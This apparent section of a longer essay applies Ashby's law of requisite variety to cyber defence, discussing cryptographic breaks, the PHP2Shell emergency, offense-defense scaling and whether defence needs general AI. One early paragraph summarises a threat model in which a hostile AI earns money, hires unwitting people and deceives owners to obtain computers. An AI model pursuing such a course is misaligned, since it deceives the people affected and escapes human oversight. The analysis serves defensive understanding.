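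Peterson and colleagues don't think secure computing requires much new research. Most of the techniques, including capability-based security, date from the 1960s and 1970s, and would be adequate if society could rebuild computing on them. The obstacle is a multi-trillion-dollar stock of software and hardware built on foundations that nobody can secure. They hope for a "genetic takeover", in which a new system grows inside the old one without competing with it at first, as personal computers did beside mainframes. They compare this to building codes that require earthquake reinforcement whenever owners renovate. But they expect a major attack to make things worse, because frightened institutions would spend even more on familiar techniques that don't work.

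Their pessimism about adoption now looks somewhat overdone. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's programmers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, and Vander Stoep reports Rust in its firmware and a Linux kernel driver. The HACMS engineers also strengthened an existing helicopter instead of starting again. Still, changing the language of new code is a much smaller step than rebuilding computing on capabilities.

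Critics of this approach point out that a hostile AI may not need to break into anything important. It could earn money, hire people who don't know whom they are working for, and buy what it wants. If it needed a few thousand computers to run on, it could probably get them by deceiving their owners. Secure software can't help much when an authorized person approves every step. Some optimists reply that people with specialized AI and good proof tools could secure most networks before general AI becomes dangerous, but this doesn't answer the objection about money.

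Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems often fail because their designers drew the boundary too narrowly, around a mechanism and its direct users, and overlooked the wider society. AI that uses ordinary language becomes part of more human activity than its designers may expect, which widens the boundary further. They also consider proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative, because nobody understands the inner workings of such systems well enough. They would put simpler, well-understood systems around the AI as guards.

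Even perfect foundations would therefore leave a defender to deal with fraud, persuasion and the misuse of legitimate access. This doesn't contradict Peterson and colleagues, who call security a prerequisite but don't say it is enough.

### A barrier made of mathematics

Cryptography is an unusually hard test of a structural constraint, because attackers can study the barrier for decades without touching the defender's system. As long as the mathematics holds, every trick an eavesdropper tries on an encrypted message fails. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. The protection therefore assumes that the problem is hard, which is still an open question.

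In RSA, a widely used scheme, the problem is factoring. A public key contains the product N of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can break the key. The best general method on an ordinary computer takes roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. This barrier has worn down gradually as computers and software have improved. The public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it fell twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents had adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on machines that were standing idle.

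By the formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis warned that many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. But a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much computation as an 896-bit one. Defenders can stay ahead of this kind of progress by using longer keys, and US standards ruled out 1,024-bit RSA keys more than a decade ago.

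A discovery in mathematics can lower the barrier much faster. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, in tests of models it had not released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. So the barrier had always been lower than people thought, and they had trusted it because every public attempt to break it had failed.

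The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. US agencies had already acknowledged the discoveries on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote them as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to work out what had broken on the day the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive US networks to look for certain algorithms in their systems. The list did not include RSA, but it did include elliptic curves, the basis of another family of public-key schemes, other than two large ones. Valsorda inferred that the common 256-bit curves, which secure most web connections that lack newer protection, are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst was less sure,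 because the NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred the same large curves and long RSA keys, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack. This objection weakens the inference considerably, but it doesn't show that the curves are safe.

Other defenses depend on these algorithms and can fail with them, even if they look separate. For example, phones and computers check a digital signature before they install a software update. Someone who could forge that signature could replace a memory-safe program, or a formally verified one, with any program they liked.

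### Replacing the barrier

The response to the discoveries is to replace the old barrier with another. NIST has standardized "post-quantum" schemes, chosen to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newly found weaknesses don't affect these standards because the standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight large technology companies, including these two, backed a faster transition.

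This requires little variety from defenders, who need only one new scheme. The hard part is deploying it everywhere before attackers can use the weakness.

Past experience isn't encouraging. DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let a computer check that it has the right internet address for a website. Hurst recalls that the US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to adopt it, with guidance and a pilot project to help. Nearly seventeen years later, scans still find federal domains without signatures. Some equipment is even harder to upgrade, because its owner must replace a circuit board to change the algorithm that checks its software.

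Adding a new safeguard is also not enough while systems still accept the old one. A web browser trusts a list of "root" authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. If an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every browser that still accepts that root is exposed, even if it also accepts the new one. An eavesdropper may also have already recorded encrypted messages, and upgrading both ends of the connection later won't protect those recordings.

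The new barrier could turn out to be weak too. Its main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic released a faster quantum method for some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, concludes that the method poses no practical threat. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer and are still far out of reach. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also finds that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

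The attack matters because it means that enlarging each component of the lattice would raise security much more slowly than designers used to think. The standards keep the component size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the speedup doesn't apply to them in the same way. But CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and it is unknown whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

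CIRG therefore recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But the failures may not be independent, since the same AI models can work on both problems. The most widely available hybrid pairs a 256-bit curve with ML-KEM, so if Valsorda is right about those curves, it already depends on ML-KEM alone.

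CIRG also advises designers to make individual schemes quick to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, goes further and calls this agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, the real measure of readiness. An agile system is less simple than a fixed barrier because its owner has to follow the research, decide when a scheme is no longer safe, and replace it without breaking anything. This is active regulation, but it is slower and less frequent than judging every incoming message.

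AI can also find weak barriers before anyone relies on them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. If HAWK had already been in millions of devices, their owners would now face the same kind of hurried replacement.

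### Ways around the barrier

Many attacks exploit something a constraint doesn't cover and leave the constraint itself intact. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens broke the protection on nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks, even though other researchers had proved the exchange of messages they attacked secure. The proof was correct, but it didn't specify when a device should install its encryption key. By replaying one message, an attacker could make a device install the same key again and reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which exposed some of the device's traffic. Manufacturers could fix this in software and keep the same cipher.

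In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and they arose because the proofs had made false assumptions about the unverified code. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence for verification, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look for bugs.

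Almost every software proof relies on assumptions about hardware that real hardware breaks. In early 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, which affected many Intel processors. To save time, these processors carried out some instructions before checking whether the program had permission. They discarded the forbidden results, but traces remained in the cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing its own access to memory, a program could work out data it wasn't allowed to read. The seL4 kernel ran on some of these processors, and its developers had to change it even though its proof contained no error. Another attack, Rowhammer, reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. A bounds check can't prevent this, because the program never writes to the wrong address.

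Attackers can also get in through people. Paoletto cites IBM's claim that human error causes most data breaches. A caller who persuades an employee to give up a password bypasses the encryption, the memory-safe code and the verified kernel.

Designers can also block some human mistakes. In 2017 Google began requiring its staff to log in with physical security keys. The key signs a message that includes the address of the website requesting the signature, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one, even if the employee is fooled. *Google: Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (Krebs, 2018) reports that none of the company's more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. A thief can still steal the record of a completed login or persuade a help desk to reset the account. And many of these keys sign with P-256, one of the curves Valsorda thinks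 may be broken.

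## What changes when the disturbance is an opponent

In Ashby's basic game, the regulator moves second. It sees the disturbance and responds before the outcome begins to form. But defenders of computer systems often have to move first. Programmers publish software and administrators set access rules, and attackers can then take their time studying both for gaps.

The three-row table that introduced Ashby's game shows how much the order of moves matters. Each of its rows and columns contains exactly one *a*. A regulator that moves second gets an *a* every time. If it has to announce its column first, a hostile D picks a row where that column has another letter, and the regulator never gets an *a*. If it commits first but secretly, choosing a column at random, it gets an *a* with probability 1/3 whatever D does.

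Both sides have the same moves in all three cases, so you can't tell who will win by counting moves. Randomness hurts a regulator that can see the disturbance, but it helps one that has to commit first, because the opponent can't be sure which row to play.

A regulator can safely announce its column if every entry in it is acceptable. The γ column of Ashby's five-row table has the acceptable outcome *a* in four rows, but an opponent who knows the regulator will choose γ will play the fifth. A structural constraint that produces an acceptable outcome in every row therefore loses nothing by moving first, whereas active regulation has to detect the attack in time.

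Ashby briefly considered disturbances that fight back. He described a predator and its prey, whose struggle alternates between threat and parry, and treated each side's whole sequence of moves as one entry in the outcome table. He noted that this table is identical to the pay-off matrix in John von Neumann's theory of games. In his sketch of such a game, a player changes strategy only when dissatisfied with the result. Attackers who behave like this repeat what works and drop what defenders have learned to stop. The frequency of past attacks is then a poor guide to future ones, because the defense changes which attacks they use.

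### One gap in a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and a defender has an answer to 999 of them. If attacks arrive at random, one in a thousand succeeds. The uncertainty about whether the next attack will succeed is only 0.011 bits, compared with about ten bits for which attack it will be, so the defender is an excellent regulator when judged by average entropy.

An opponent who can test each of 1,000 attacks once, without any risk, always finds the one gap in the defense. This takes about 500 tries on average, because the gap is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. Choosing attacks at random, with repeats, would take 1,000 tries on average, so keeping track of failures only halves the search. Ashby set the same comparison as an exercise with playing cards, where finding a particular card in a pack of 52 takes 26.5 draws on average if you go through the pack in order,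 and 52 if you return each card and reshuffle.

The bigger difference is that a random disturbance that gets through is no more likely to come again, while an attacker who has found a gap can use it every time. Every attack then succeeds, leaving no uncertainty about the result. Average entropy is therefore lowest both for a defense that never fails and for one that always fails, which makes it the wrong measure against an opponent.

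The defender needs to know whether any row lacks an acceptable reply, and what an attacker would have to risk to find such a row. Ashby's first proof, which counts rows and ignores how often each comes up, suits this problem better than his entropy proof. But it leaves out the attacker's risk in searching, which can change the result completely.

Suppose each failed try has a chance q of ending the campaign, perhaps because the defender notices it and locks the attacker out. If one attack in N works, the attacker reaches it with probability

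(1 − (1 − q)^N)/(Nq).

| Chance that a failed try ends the campaign | Chance of reaching the one gap in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

If each failed try has a 1% chance of being detected, the attacker reaches the gap only about one time in ten, even though the defender has no more answers than before. Detection can also make up for poor coverage. With ten gaps instead of one, the attacker gets through about half the time, but raising the chance of detection to 10% cuts this to about 9%.

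These figures assume that the campaign really ends. If 20 attackers each try the attacks in their own random order, the chance that at least one reaches the gap is 88%. An attacker who can return under a new identity and resume from the same place needs only about five extra identities on average. AI agents make both approaches easier because one operator can run many copies.

Attackers can also search for gaps in a defense without being seen. They can install their own copy of widely used software and test exploits against it, so the defender may see only the final, successful attempt. Detection works better when the gap depends on something attackers can't copy, such as the layout of a company's network or the habits of its staff.

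### Learning only from errors

Some defenders find out about attacks only from the damage. Ashby proved formally that such a regulator can't be perfect, but there is also a simpler argument in terms of communication. The better a thermostat holds a water bath's temperature steady, the less information it gets from that temperature. If it held the temperature perfectly steady, it would get none and couldn't go on regulating.

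The owner of a defense that fails on half of all days learns one bit of information a day about whether it is working. If the defense fails on only one day in a thousand, the owner learns about 0.011 bits a day. A long quiet period is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ten years without a loss is consistent with a yearly risk as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but an opponent may have spent those ten years preparing, which could raise it.

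Error control still works well when a small error warns of a large one, as in the water bath. A company that loses one laptop to malware, for example, may be able to save the rest. The theft of a secret signing key comes with no such warning, since a thief either has the key or doesn't. When the first error is a catastrophe, the defender has to get information from somewhere other than its own losses, or rely on a structural constraint that needs no information.

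Ashby noted that people may shiver because their temperature has dropped, or before it drops, because they see something that will make them cold. Security companies get a similar early warning from honeypots, which are decoy servers with nothing valuable on them. A break-in at a honeypot is a small error that the defender has arranged to be harmless. Companies also pay hackers to attack their systems so that they can learn from failures without losing anything important. But honeypots mostly catch attackers who try many targets, since someone who wants one particular secret may never touch a decoy.

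### Speed as part of capacity

A regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. That capacity is a rate, measured in bits per second, so a slow regulator can fail even if it has a good reply to every disturbance.

Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely attacks arrives every minute. A team of analysts has the right reply to each but takes 20 minutes to identify an attack. At 10 bits each, the attacks amount to 600 bits an hour, and the team can handle only 30. A program that applied the analysts' 1,024 rules within a minute would close the gap without adding any new replies. The team has enough variety but can't use it fast enough, so it needs automation rather than a broader intelligence.

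Delay matters as well as capacity. A ship full of letters can carry more information in a day than a telegraph cable. But a port needs to hear about a perishable cargo before it arrives, so merchants send that message by cable. Ashby compared this with the fatty sheaths that speed up nerve signals to the brain. Similarly, a defense with enough capacity to analyze every attack perfectly still fails if it finishes an hour after the data is stolen.

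### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% or more of all websites, had to quickly repair two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes the discovery. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives dates for the repair, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects what Amazon and others reported about the attacks.

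| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 30 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| August 11 | A Calif researcher and OpenAI separately report the main flaw |
| September 25 | PHP developers propose a fix |
| October 17 | Someone tries an exploit on one of Amazon's honeypots |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' public identifiers begin to circulate online |
| October 21, about 02:00 | The earliest of several demonstration exploits that Amazon found appears |
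| October 21, before 08:00 | The software company Chainguard publishes the fix early |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day ahead of schedule |

The developers had 71 days between the first report and the release, but only 23 hours after the leak. They could have started much earlier, because one of them noticed the first signs of the main flaw in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

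Releasing the fix also showed attackers where the flaw was. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, says that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Chainguard's early release therefore gave attackers more than six hours to study the fix before most defenders could install it.

Attackers can become more dangerous by getting faster, without gaining any variety. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every two days after a patch is released. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, only 0.003% of the machines will still be unpatched when they finish. If they need one day, 71% will be, even though the attackers have the same single exploit in both cases. If defenders speed up too, so that the number halves every six hours, about 6% will be unpatched after a day.

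Attacks increased quickly. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, and *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions by October 22. Far fewer attempts are known to have succeeded. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the threat as real but without widespread break-ins.

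The worst known case came to light on October 25. The security company Dream found traces of an apparently AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls. There may be other victims who haven't noticed, since a careful intruder causes no visible error for the owner to learn from.

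The developers also had to find every place in PHP where the main flaw could occur, and their fix changed 390 files. Dusch told Barnes that "if we miss one it's a problem". Four weeks later, PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Automation without generality

The PHP emergency was a problem of speed, but parts of the work were slow for different reasons. Choosing and writing the repair took expert judgment. AI helps the PHP team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it.

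Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That is only about one report a day, but the few people who could judge them also had other work. Grouping the reports helps because ten reports of one flaw need only one repair. A more general AI might have designed the repair sooner, but we can't tell from this case because people kept that job.

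Delivering the repair was a different kind of problem because PHP's developers publish source code, which other organizations turn into the packages people install. The fix had to pass through several versions of Linux, the official container images, and other images built on those. After the leak, the Foundation couldn't release the fix immediately because this packaging wasn't finished.

Website operators then had to install the update. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) recounts that they spent many hours on basic questions, such as whether a server used PHP at all, who supplied the right package, and whether the update had worked. Operators with an up-to-date inventory and an ordinary update program could answer these questions without having to understand an unfamiliar attack. The hosting company DreamHost, for example, applied the updates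 across its entire network.

Many machines will probably never get the fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might stay unpatched. Even a very capable AI at the PHP Foundation couldn't help a server whose owner has forgotten about it, though a simple automatic updater installed years earlier might have.

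Other measures needed even less understanding of the particular attack. Web firewall providers, including Cloudflare, prepared filtering rules before the release, which protected some sites that hadn't yet updated. Companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline. Taking a website offline stops every attack through it, known or unknown, but the owner has to be able to tolerate an outage.

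Speed has its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Companies can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and watching for problems. This is error control, because small errors help protect against large ones. But each hour of watching gives attackers another hour to exploit the machines not yet updated.

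So the case is strong evidence that defenders need automation, especially for packaging and installing repairs, but much weaker evidence that they need general AI. Generality is most likely to have mattered in finding the flaw and designing the repair, but the longest delay in those stages began with a disagreement among people who already knew something was wrong.

### Advantages on each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers, then considered how AI might affect each. He found no single answer to which side AI will help, and he treats his assessments as preliminary. Some of the arguments can be restated directly in Ashby's terms.

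The first advantage he lists for defenders is that they determine the digital terrain. This means they can change the outcome table, as Google did when it adopted Rust for new Android code. However, attackers can inspect the terrain before they act.

Defenders can also observe their own networks, while an intruder starts out knowing little about them. Exploring a network produces activity that the defender can notice. A company can improve its chance of catching an intruder by leaving a false password in a file where no employee has reason to use it. Any attempt to log in with that password is almost certainly an attack. In the earlier example, a move that used the false password would have a nearly 100% chance of ending the campaign, instead of 1%.

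Defenders also benefit because attackers may have to get through several defenses in turn. If an attack needs five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. The campaign that Dream uncovered had at least two steps. The PHP flaw gave the attackers only the rights of the PHP process, so they used another exploit against the operating system to gain full control of the servers. Fixing either flaw beforehand would have stopped that route to full control.

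More capable attackers erode this advantage quickly. If AI raises their success rate at each step from 80% to 95%, their overall success rate rises from 33% to 77%. The steps may not be independent either, since one stolen administrator's password can open several layers.

Attackers need only one success, and they can choose whom to strike and when. Lohn also lists as advantages for attackers that defenders need reliability, have more bureaucracy, and often share weaknesses with one another. All three were present in the PHP emergency, when the developers hesitated because a repair might break other software, the team needed consensus, and a single flaw exposed a large part of the web.

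Many of the defenders' advantages help only if they use them. A company that never reads its logs doesn't benefit from its ability to observe its own network. Lohn points out that smaller organizations can't afford large teams or the most talented defenders. Automation may therefore help them more than it helps a large bank that already has people watching around the clock.

### What happens as both sides invest more

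Cheap AI could increase both attackers' and defenders' efforts at the same time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the effects of such growth in several kinds of conflict, including attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities. In its model of those attacks, growing investment on both sides favors attackers at first, then defenders once investment is high enough.

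As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
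|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search badly, the defender rarely finds the same flaws as the attacker, so if both search more, the attacker gains more usable flaws. The defender has usually repaired a flaw by the time the attacker finds it when both search very well. The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds half of all the flaws. But a defender who can't tolerate a single break-in benefits little until both sides find far more than half, because an attacker with nine usable flaws is about as dangerous as one with 25.

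The result depends on repairs being installed. If half the machines never install them, the attacker can use any flaw it finds against those machines, even if the defender has also found it. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker has 99 usable flaws on those machines instead of one. Better searching then helps attackers against neglected machines while protecting well-maintained ones. New code also keeps adding flaws, which can delay the point at which defenders benefit.

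This calculation gives both sides the same ability to search, so it supports the idea that defenders need tools about as good as the attackers' at finding flaws, at least in software with many flaws. The calculation doesn't require those tools to be good at anything else.

### The attacker's own requisite variety

The attacker is a regulator too. Its acceptable outcomes are successful break-ins, and the defender's moves are the disturbances it must overcome. If a defender can arrange its system in 16 ways and each needs a different exploit, an attacker with four exploits can succeed against at most four of them. Even an attacker with all 16 exploits will succeed only one time in 16 if the defender picks an arrangement at random and keeps it secret, and the attacker gets only one try, because it doesn't know which exploit to use.

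Operating systems defend themselves this way when they load parts of a program at random places in memory, so an exploit has to guess where its target is. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham and colleagues tested an early version with only about 65,000 possible positions, on a web server that restarted after each wrong guess without choosing a new position. Their attack tried one position after another until it broke in. Because nothing limited the number of guesses, the defender's extra variety delayed the break-in by only 216 seconds on average. Choosing a new position after each crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses. Shutting the server down after ten crashes would have stopped nearly all such attacks, but might have let an attacker cause outages on purpose.

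Something similar, though unplanned, may have limited the damage from PHP2Shell. In a video that Tsai links to, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explains that the exploit has to reach the same slot on a server more than once. That is fairly easy on a test machine with no other visitors. On a busy website, other people's requests keep changing the order in which the server uses its slots, so the attacker can't easily predict where the next request will go.

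How much variety an attacker needs also depends on the goal. A criminal who wants money from any company can accept almost any successful break-in, and can leave a well-defended company for the next one. A spy who wants one particular document has far fewer acceptable outcomes. The document's owner can't count on the spy going elsewhere, but can move the document, plant false copies, or cut off access while investigating, and the spy needs a response to each of these moves.

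## Whether enough variety requires general AI

According to premises 3 and 4, a collection of narrow systems has too little variety, and only general AI can supply the rest. If variety means only the number of possible responses, both premises are false. A short program that generates random 128-bit encryption keys has 2¹²⁸ possible outputs and no intelligence.

A defender needs many possible responses and has to choose one that suits the attack. When none does, someone has to invent a new one. In Ashby's outcome table, each row is an attack and each column is a response, so choosing means picking the right column for the row, and inventing means adding a column. His law limits what a regulator can achieve with a fixed set of columns, so it doesn't cover invention. An AI that can take on unfamiliar tasks seems most likely to matter when new responses have to be invented.

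### Variety from chance and selection

The immune system produces new responses without any general intelligence. Each B cell, a kind of white blood cell, makes one antibody, a protein that sticks to molecules of a particular shape. People have only about 20,000 genes for proteins, far too few to include one for every antibody, so each developing B cell assembles its antibody genes at random from gene segments. For the antibody's heavy chain, it joins one of about 40 V segments, one of 23 D segments and one of 6 J segments, which allows about 5,500 combinations. The light chain allows about 320, so there are about 1.8 million possible pairs of heavy and light chains.

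Random changes at the joins between segments greatly increase the number of possible antibodies. *Commonality despite exceptional diversity in the baseline human antibody repertoire* (Briney, Inderbitzin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that at least 10¹² different antibodies are possible before any infection, or about 40 bits. An adult's blood contains only about five billion B cells, so it can hold at most half a percent of these antibodies at once.

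The body destroys or silences many of the cells whose antibodies stick to its own tissues. When an infection arrives, the cells whose antibodies stick to the invader multiply. Their copies mutate, and those that stick better multiply more. The immune system thus finds useful new responses through random mutation and selection. But it is still a narrow system, however varied its antibodies are. It can't catch a baseball, as Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) point out in *Special Operations Forces*.

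Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that searches in a similar way. It has four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that should stay near the center. Each unit also has a switch with 25 settings, whose values Ashby took from a printed table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a needle strays too far, a relay moves that unit's switch to another setting. This continues until the needles settle, and the machine then keeps the settings it has found.

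Ashby called this method "hunt and stick". He thought "trial and error" was misleading, because there are many trials and the important event is the success at the end. The relay receives only one bit of information, whether the needles are within their limits. It can reject bad settings without containing any theory of why they are bad.

A defender could use the same method to configure a firewall. A program would try random sets of rules until it found one that blocked a test attack and kept the company's website working. The program wouldn't need to understand the attack, but someone would have to write a test that separates good rules from bad ones. If the test contained only old attacks, the program might settle on rules that let a new one through.

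The Principia Cybernetica bacterium, with its two actions, needs even less machinery. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the food around it has been increasing, it swims longer before tumbling, so on average it moves toward food even though it has no map.

### What blind search costs

If each random try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average. If only one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations worked and each try took a second, the search would take about four and a half days. The machine is much faster in practice because many combinations work. Ashby accepted that such regulators are slow and clumsy, but said they are easier to build and maintain than more direct ones and less easily upset by minor damage.

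The immune system is also slow. It usually takes a week or more to produce large numbers of antibodies against an unfamiliar infection, and the patient may die first. It is wasteful too. Well over nine in ten developing T cells, another kind of white blood cell, die in the thymus, most of them because their receptors are useless or dangerous. When this screening fails, the immune system can attack the body's own tissues.

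Bacteria can rely on blind search because a population survives the loss of most of its members. If a poison kills 99% of a million bacteria, the remaining 10,000 can replace the losses in seven doublings, which takes a few hours in good conditions. A company that guards one secret can't recover this way.

Defenders can avoid many of these losses by searching in a simulated copy of their system. A program can let the simulated network fail a million times, and each failure uses only computing time. But the copy has to resemble the real network closely, and the search can prepare defenders only for attacks that a person or program has put into the simulation.

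Search becomes much faster if one test can rule out many possibilities. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the 10⁷³ or so in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take about 10⁵⁷ centuries. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, about 243 questions would be enough, which would take just over four minutes at one question a second.

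When one of the last 1,000 changes to a program has broken it, programmers can find the mistake in about ten tests. They test the version halfway through, discard the half that can't contain the mistake, and repeat. A simple tool can run all the tests. This method doesn't work on every problem. If a login page shows only whether a whole password is right, a guesser can't rule out half the possibilities at a time. General intelligence is most useful for finding a good way to divide a problem when nobody has found one before.

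### Dividing a defense into parts

A system is reducible, in Ashby's sense, if it consists of parts that don't affect one another. He thought people took reducibility for granted, so he described a world without it, in which turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. No organized life could survive there. He concluded that whether anyone can design a large regulator in a reasonable time probably depends on whether the regulator can be reducible.

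When a defense is reducible, meaning that the right response in each part depends only on what happens there, the variety of its parts multiplies. Ten narrow systems with 32 responses each have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, joint responses, but their designers have to build only 320. This is a serious problem for premise 3, because a few narrow systems can together have enormous variety.

Attacks that cross the boundaries between parts are harder to stop. Suppose a company's mail filter sometimes detects an unusual message from a supplier, and its payment system sometimes receives a change to that supplier's bank details. Either event alone is usually harmless, but the two together usually mean fraud. If the payment system has no access to the email, it has to either block legitimate changes along with fraudulent ones or let both through. One bit from the mail filter, indicating whether it had detected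 an unusual message, would let the payment system distinguish them.

So the two systems need a connection, not a general intelligence, but somebody has to know to connect them. A company with 100 narrow systems has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an attacker can look for a combination that nobody thought to check. A general AI that reads the records of all 100 systems may notice such a combination, which is probably the best argument for premise 3.

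Some narrow regulators adjust to changing conditions by themselves. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* describes traffic lights that organized themselves around the flow of vehicles and performed close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density. A traditional method that didn't adapt did worse. This is good evidence that adaptation doesn't require generality, though drivers, unlike military adversaries, don't study the lights to defeat them.

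### Variety at each scale

Norman and Bar-Yam argue that Ashby's law leaves out the scale of a response. A limb moves only when many muscle fibers contract together, and fibers that act together can't also act independently. Any system therefore has to give up some variety at small scales to get variety at large ones.

Suppose a company has 12 security programs, each of which can be on or off.

| How the programs act | Possible patterns | Largest number that must act together |
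|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4,096 | 1 |
| In three groups of four | 8 | 4 |
| All together | 2 | 12 |

The multiscale version of the law requires enough variety at each scale where disturbances occur. A defender can have enough variety in total and still fail because that variety is at the wrong scale. A security team that can only respond by shutting down the whole network will do more harm than most malware on a single laptop would. Conversely, a thousand programs that each clean one laptop can't coordinate the replacement of the company's encryption.

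According to Norman and Bar-Yam, central control suits large-scale action, while small and varied problems need local units that decide for themselves. Local details get lost as reports travel up a hierarchy, so orders from the top can't take them into account. A central AI that received only summaries would have the same problem, however intelligent it was. This favors a mixture of local and central systems, but it doesn't settle whether they should be narrow or general, since a company could run a copy of a general model on every laptop.

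Their own subject is when armies should use special operations forces, which they compare to an immune system. The trade-off between scale and variety follows from simple counting, but their military advice rests mostly on the biological comparison, and they don't measure how well differently organized armies perform.

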